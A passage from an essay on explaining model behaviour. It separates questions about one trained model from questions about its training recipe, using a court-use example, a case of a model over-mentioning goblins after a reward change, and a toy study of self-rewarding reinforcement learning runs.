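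### One model or a recipe

Bogaert and colleagues worry that if a court used such a system, a defendant could receive many different explanations of the same judgment from equally accurate models. Presenting just one of them would be partly arbitrary.

Whether the explanation is correct is a separate question from whether the court's use of this model was arbitrary. The court used one model with fixed weights, and an explanation of how that model reached the judgment isn't wrong just because another seed would have produced a model with different reasons. It was arbitrary that the court had this model rather than one of the others. The defendant has good grounds to object to that, but a better explanation wouldn't help.

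Late changes raise the same two questions, one about a particular model and one about the training recipe. Someone who wants to know why GPT-5.4 mentions goblins is asking about one model, and should hold the random choices in training fixed, as MAGIC does. OpenAI also had to know whether removing the reward and filtering the data would keep goblins out of the next model. That question is about the recipe, because the next model will come from a new training run with new random choices. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect single-model answers over many seeds would answer the recipe question, but a perfect answer about the recipe would not explain any particular model.

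How much chance affects the result of a training run depends on the training method. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 reinforcement learning runs that started from the same small Qwen model and used the same prompts in the same order. The model chose its own rewards by answering one of two questions. The results included a model that loved the universe, a Party loyalist and one that wrote hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls it a toy project, and self-chosen rewards probably amplify early chance differences much more than usual.

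Even so, it suggests a gap in the explanation for the goblins. The Nerdy reward may explain why creatures and playful metaphors became more common, but not why goblins in particular became so common. Perhaps the pretraining data made goblins the most likely creature to appear, or perhaps a few early answers happened to mention them, scored well and started the loop. OpenAI would have to repeat the training with several seeds to tell these apart. If wizards became common in some runs instead, the choice of goblins would have been partly luck.
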